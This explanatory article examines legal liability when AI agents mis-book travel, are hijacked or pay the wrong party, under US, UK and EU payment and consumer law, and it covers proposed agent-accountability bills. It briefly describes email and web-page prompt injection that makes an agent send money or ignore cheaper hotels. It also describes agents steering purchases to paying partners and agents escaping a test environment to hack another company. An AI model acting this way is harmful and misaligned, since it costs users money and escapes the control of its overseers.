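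Finally, the family could rely on agency law. A human travel agent who ignored the agreed dates would have disobeyed instructions and might have to pay to correct the mistake. If replacement flights cost $1,800, the family could claim that amount, but probably not the whole $5,000. A court might apply the same reasoning to the operator, though the operator would argue that it only supplied a tool.

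Who bears the loss may also depend on what the family asked for. If they wrote "12 June" and the agent booked 19 June, the mistake is clearly the agent's. But if a British family asked for "the bank holiday weekend in May", that could mean either of two weekends, and the agent may have booked the one they didn't mean. A signed AP2 mandate would help only if it included the dates.

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking who could most easily have prevented the harm. An operator can program its agents to ask before buying anything nonrefundable, and a family can simply state a date. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. An operator whose agent skipped a required question could likewise pay for the flights. Wagman doubts that the industry will write such a rule itself,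 because each company would prefer the loss to fall on another.

### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Suppose a thief copies an agent's payment token and uses it to send himself $900 from the user's bank account. Or he hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them and sends him the $900. The user loses $900 either way, but US law may treat the two cases differently.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, but not from business accounts. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), as given in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card or code, the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers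 were no longer allowed.

The official commentary on the rule gives the example of a consumer who gives her card to a co-worker, who then spends more than she agreed to. The consumer bears the full loss. She doesn't bear the full loss if a robber or fraudster obtains the card, because the law doesn't treat her as having given it to him.

The thief with the copied token most resembles the robber. If the user reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she will generally lose at most $50 of the $900. Under eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can hold her liable for even that much only if it has given her certain disclosures. An agent that has her password and pays the wrong person $900 by mistake looks more like the co-worker, so she might lose all $900.

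Software fits these definitions badly, which leaves at least three points unsettled.

- Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, according to the text on Lexaris, a database of legislation. An agent is neither. A court might treat its payment as the consumer's own, or as the act of the company that runs it. She could lose either way, since her own payments are not unauthorised and she gave the company access.
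- In the hijacking case, the consumer can argue that the hijacker initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access. The bank can reply that the instruction came from an agent she had connected herself.
- The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an "access device" as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to make transfers. A token that only the agent can use may not qualify. If it doesn't, the exception for shared access might not apply, and a separate token could protect her better than a shared password.

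The exception is also a reason to contact the bank first when something goes wrong. It refers to telling the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised, so disconnecting the agent in the operator's app may not be enough.

| | Holiday on the wrong weekend | Stolen token | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the payment | The agent, within its limits | The thief | The thief, through the agent |
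| Protection from the bank or card company | Probably none | Strong for consumers who report it quickly | Unclear |
| Who is likely to pay | The family, unless the operator accepts the loss | Mostly the bank | The user or the bank, and perhaps an operator with poor security |
| Useful evidence | The family's instructions | A record of where the token was used | The planted message and the agent's log |

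### The position in the UK and the EU

UK law raises the same difficulty. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most £35 after a theft, unless she was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. The equivalent limit in EU law is €50. Under both laws, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, but it is unclear whether a customer who gave an agent general instructions has consented to a payment that a hijacker made it send. The bank may also argue that a customer who gave the agent her password failed to keep it safe.

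Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the customer may have to bear the first £100. These rules were written for cases where the fraudster deceives a person, and it is unclear whether they cover a deceived agent.

Neither set of rules covers the holiday, because nobody stole anything. UK credit card companies share liability with the seller for many purchases above £100, but only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented what it was selling. The family might have a stronger claim against the operator. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and limits their ability to exclude that duty. A court would have to decide whether running an agent counts as such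 a service.

New EU product liability rules apply to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. An EU family might therefore have a claim if a defective agent destroyed the family's photographs, but not if the agent booked the wrong flights. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

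### Finding the money to pay

A rule about who pays is useful only if that party has the money. The table compares five sources.

| Source | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator liability | Mistakes the law or the contract assigns to the operator | The contract may cap it, or the operator may fail |
| Fidelity bond | Theft and fraud by the operator's staff | It usually excludes honest mistakes |
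| Capital | Any loss the operator must pay | One widespread fault can use it up |
| Insurance | The mistakes and attacks listed in the policy | Exclusions and limits |
| Compensation fund | Customers of an operator that has failed | Careful operators pay for careless ones |

Bonds are common in finance. US national banks must have adequate bonds for staff who manage other people's property. People who handle a pension plan's money generally need a bond that pays out if they steal from the plan. The bond must be for at least 10 per cent of the money they handle, up to $500,000 for most plans. An ordinary bond would probably not cover a loss caused by an agent misreading a date, because nothing was stolen, or by a hijacker, who is not on the staff. It might cover the theft of customers' tokens by an engineer at the operator.

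Insurance can cover honest mistakes, but insurers may exclude losses involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. A business that gives an agent authority should check its policy for such an exclusion and ask whether its crime or cyber cover includes payments that an attacker tricks an authorised agent into making.

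The hardest losses to insure are those that strike many customers at once. Suppose an operator has 100,000 customers, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000 in a year. The expected total is

100,000 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $200,000,

or $2 per customer. The number of losses would usually be close to 100, so a reserve of $300,000 would cover almost any year.

Suppose instead that the losses come from a single fault in the model, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and would cost 10,000 customers $2,000 each. The expected annual loss is still $200,000, but the fault would cost $20 million if it occurred, and the same reserve would cover only 1.5 per cent of that. Several operators may also use the same model, so an insurer that covers all of them could face their claims in the same week. The operator can reduce this risk by releasing a new model to a few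 customers first and keeping every customer's spending cap low.

Who pays also affects how carefully people behave. If operators refunded every disappointing trip, families would have less reason to state their dates clearly, and some might claim a refund after changing their minds. If operators refunded nothing, they would have less reason to make their agents ask. A customer share like the UK's £100 gives both sides some reason to take care.

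A compensation fund could protect customers if the operator failed. In the US, a fund paid for by brokerages replaces cash and securities missing from a failed firm, up to $500,000 per customer, but doesn't compensate people for bad investments. A similar fund for agents would replace money that disappeared from an operator's accounts, but it wouldn't pay for the holiday.

### Paid placement and other conflicts of interest

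If the distant hotel had secretly paid the operator to recommend it, the booking could be a breach of loyalty as well as a careless choice, and under ordinary agency law the family might be able to claim the payment.

Conflicts like this can be hard to detect. In Riedl and Desai's example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the operator has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her budget and may never learn that she lost $25. If an operator's agents did this on a million purchases, customers would lose $25 million, but few of them would have enough at stake to sue.

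Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet transactions at launch, but that business models change. A fee like the one Meta plans for Muse doesn't necessarily make the operator disloyal. If every shop pays the same percentage, the operator has little reason to favour one over another, though it still gains when the user spends more.

Erickson would require a company to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it or have the agent decline to advise. For instance, an agent that recommends business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders had funded its platform. Disclosure works reasonably well when a person reads the recommendation before acting. It offers less protection when an agent buys groceries every week and nobody reads its messages. A ban on paid ranking would be safer for agents with standing authority. Principals can also repeat a few of the agent's searches themselves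 each month and compare the prices.

Sellers may try to influence the agent without paying the operator. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to tailor their product pages to agents, and warns that it may be hard to tell legitimate persuasion from improper interference. Many pages will fall between an accurate description of a hotel's pool, which is advertising, and hidden instructions to ignore cheaper hotels, which are an attack.

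### Liability for hacking by agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the AI platform. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone, which makes it difficult to bring a charge. One lawyer Johnson interviewed argued that only the company in the first such incident could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this.

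Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with a proposed law, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Sources differ on whether they have introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) refers to plans to do so. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" it.

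The bill would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. A business that runs its own agent with a powerful cloud token could therefore face liability if the agent broke into another company's systems, but the bill would not help a family with the wrong flights.

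Other proposals are broader. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing state law on civil wrongs and the FTC's powers over unfair practices could already support some cases. He also recommended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths connected to AI cyber incidents.

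A business can use contracts to decide who bears a loss without waiting for these bills. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require contracts with their agent suppliers that cover security, logging, incident notification and liability. Such a contract could make the operator pay for losses from actions outside written instructions, up to an amount its insurance covers, and make the business pay for losses from ambiguous instructions. A consumer usually has to accept the operator's standard terms, so it is safest for her to assume she will bear any loss the bank doesn't refund and to set the agent's limits accordingly.
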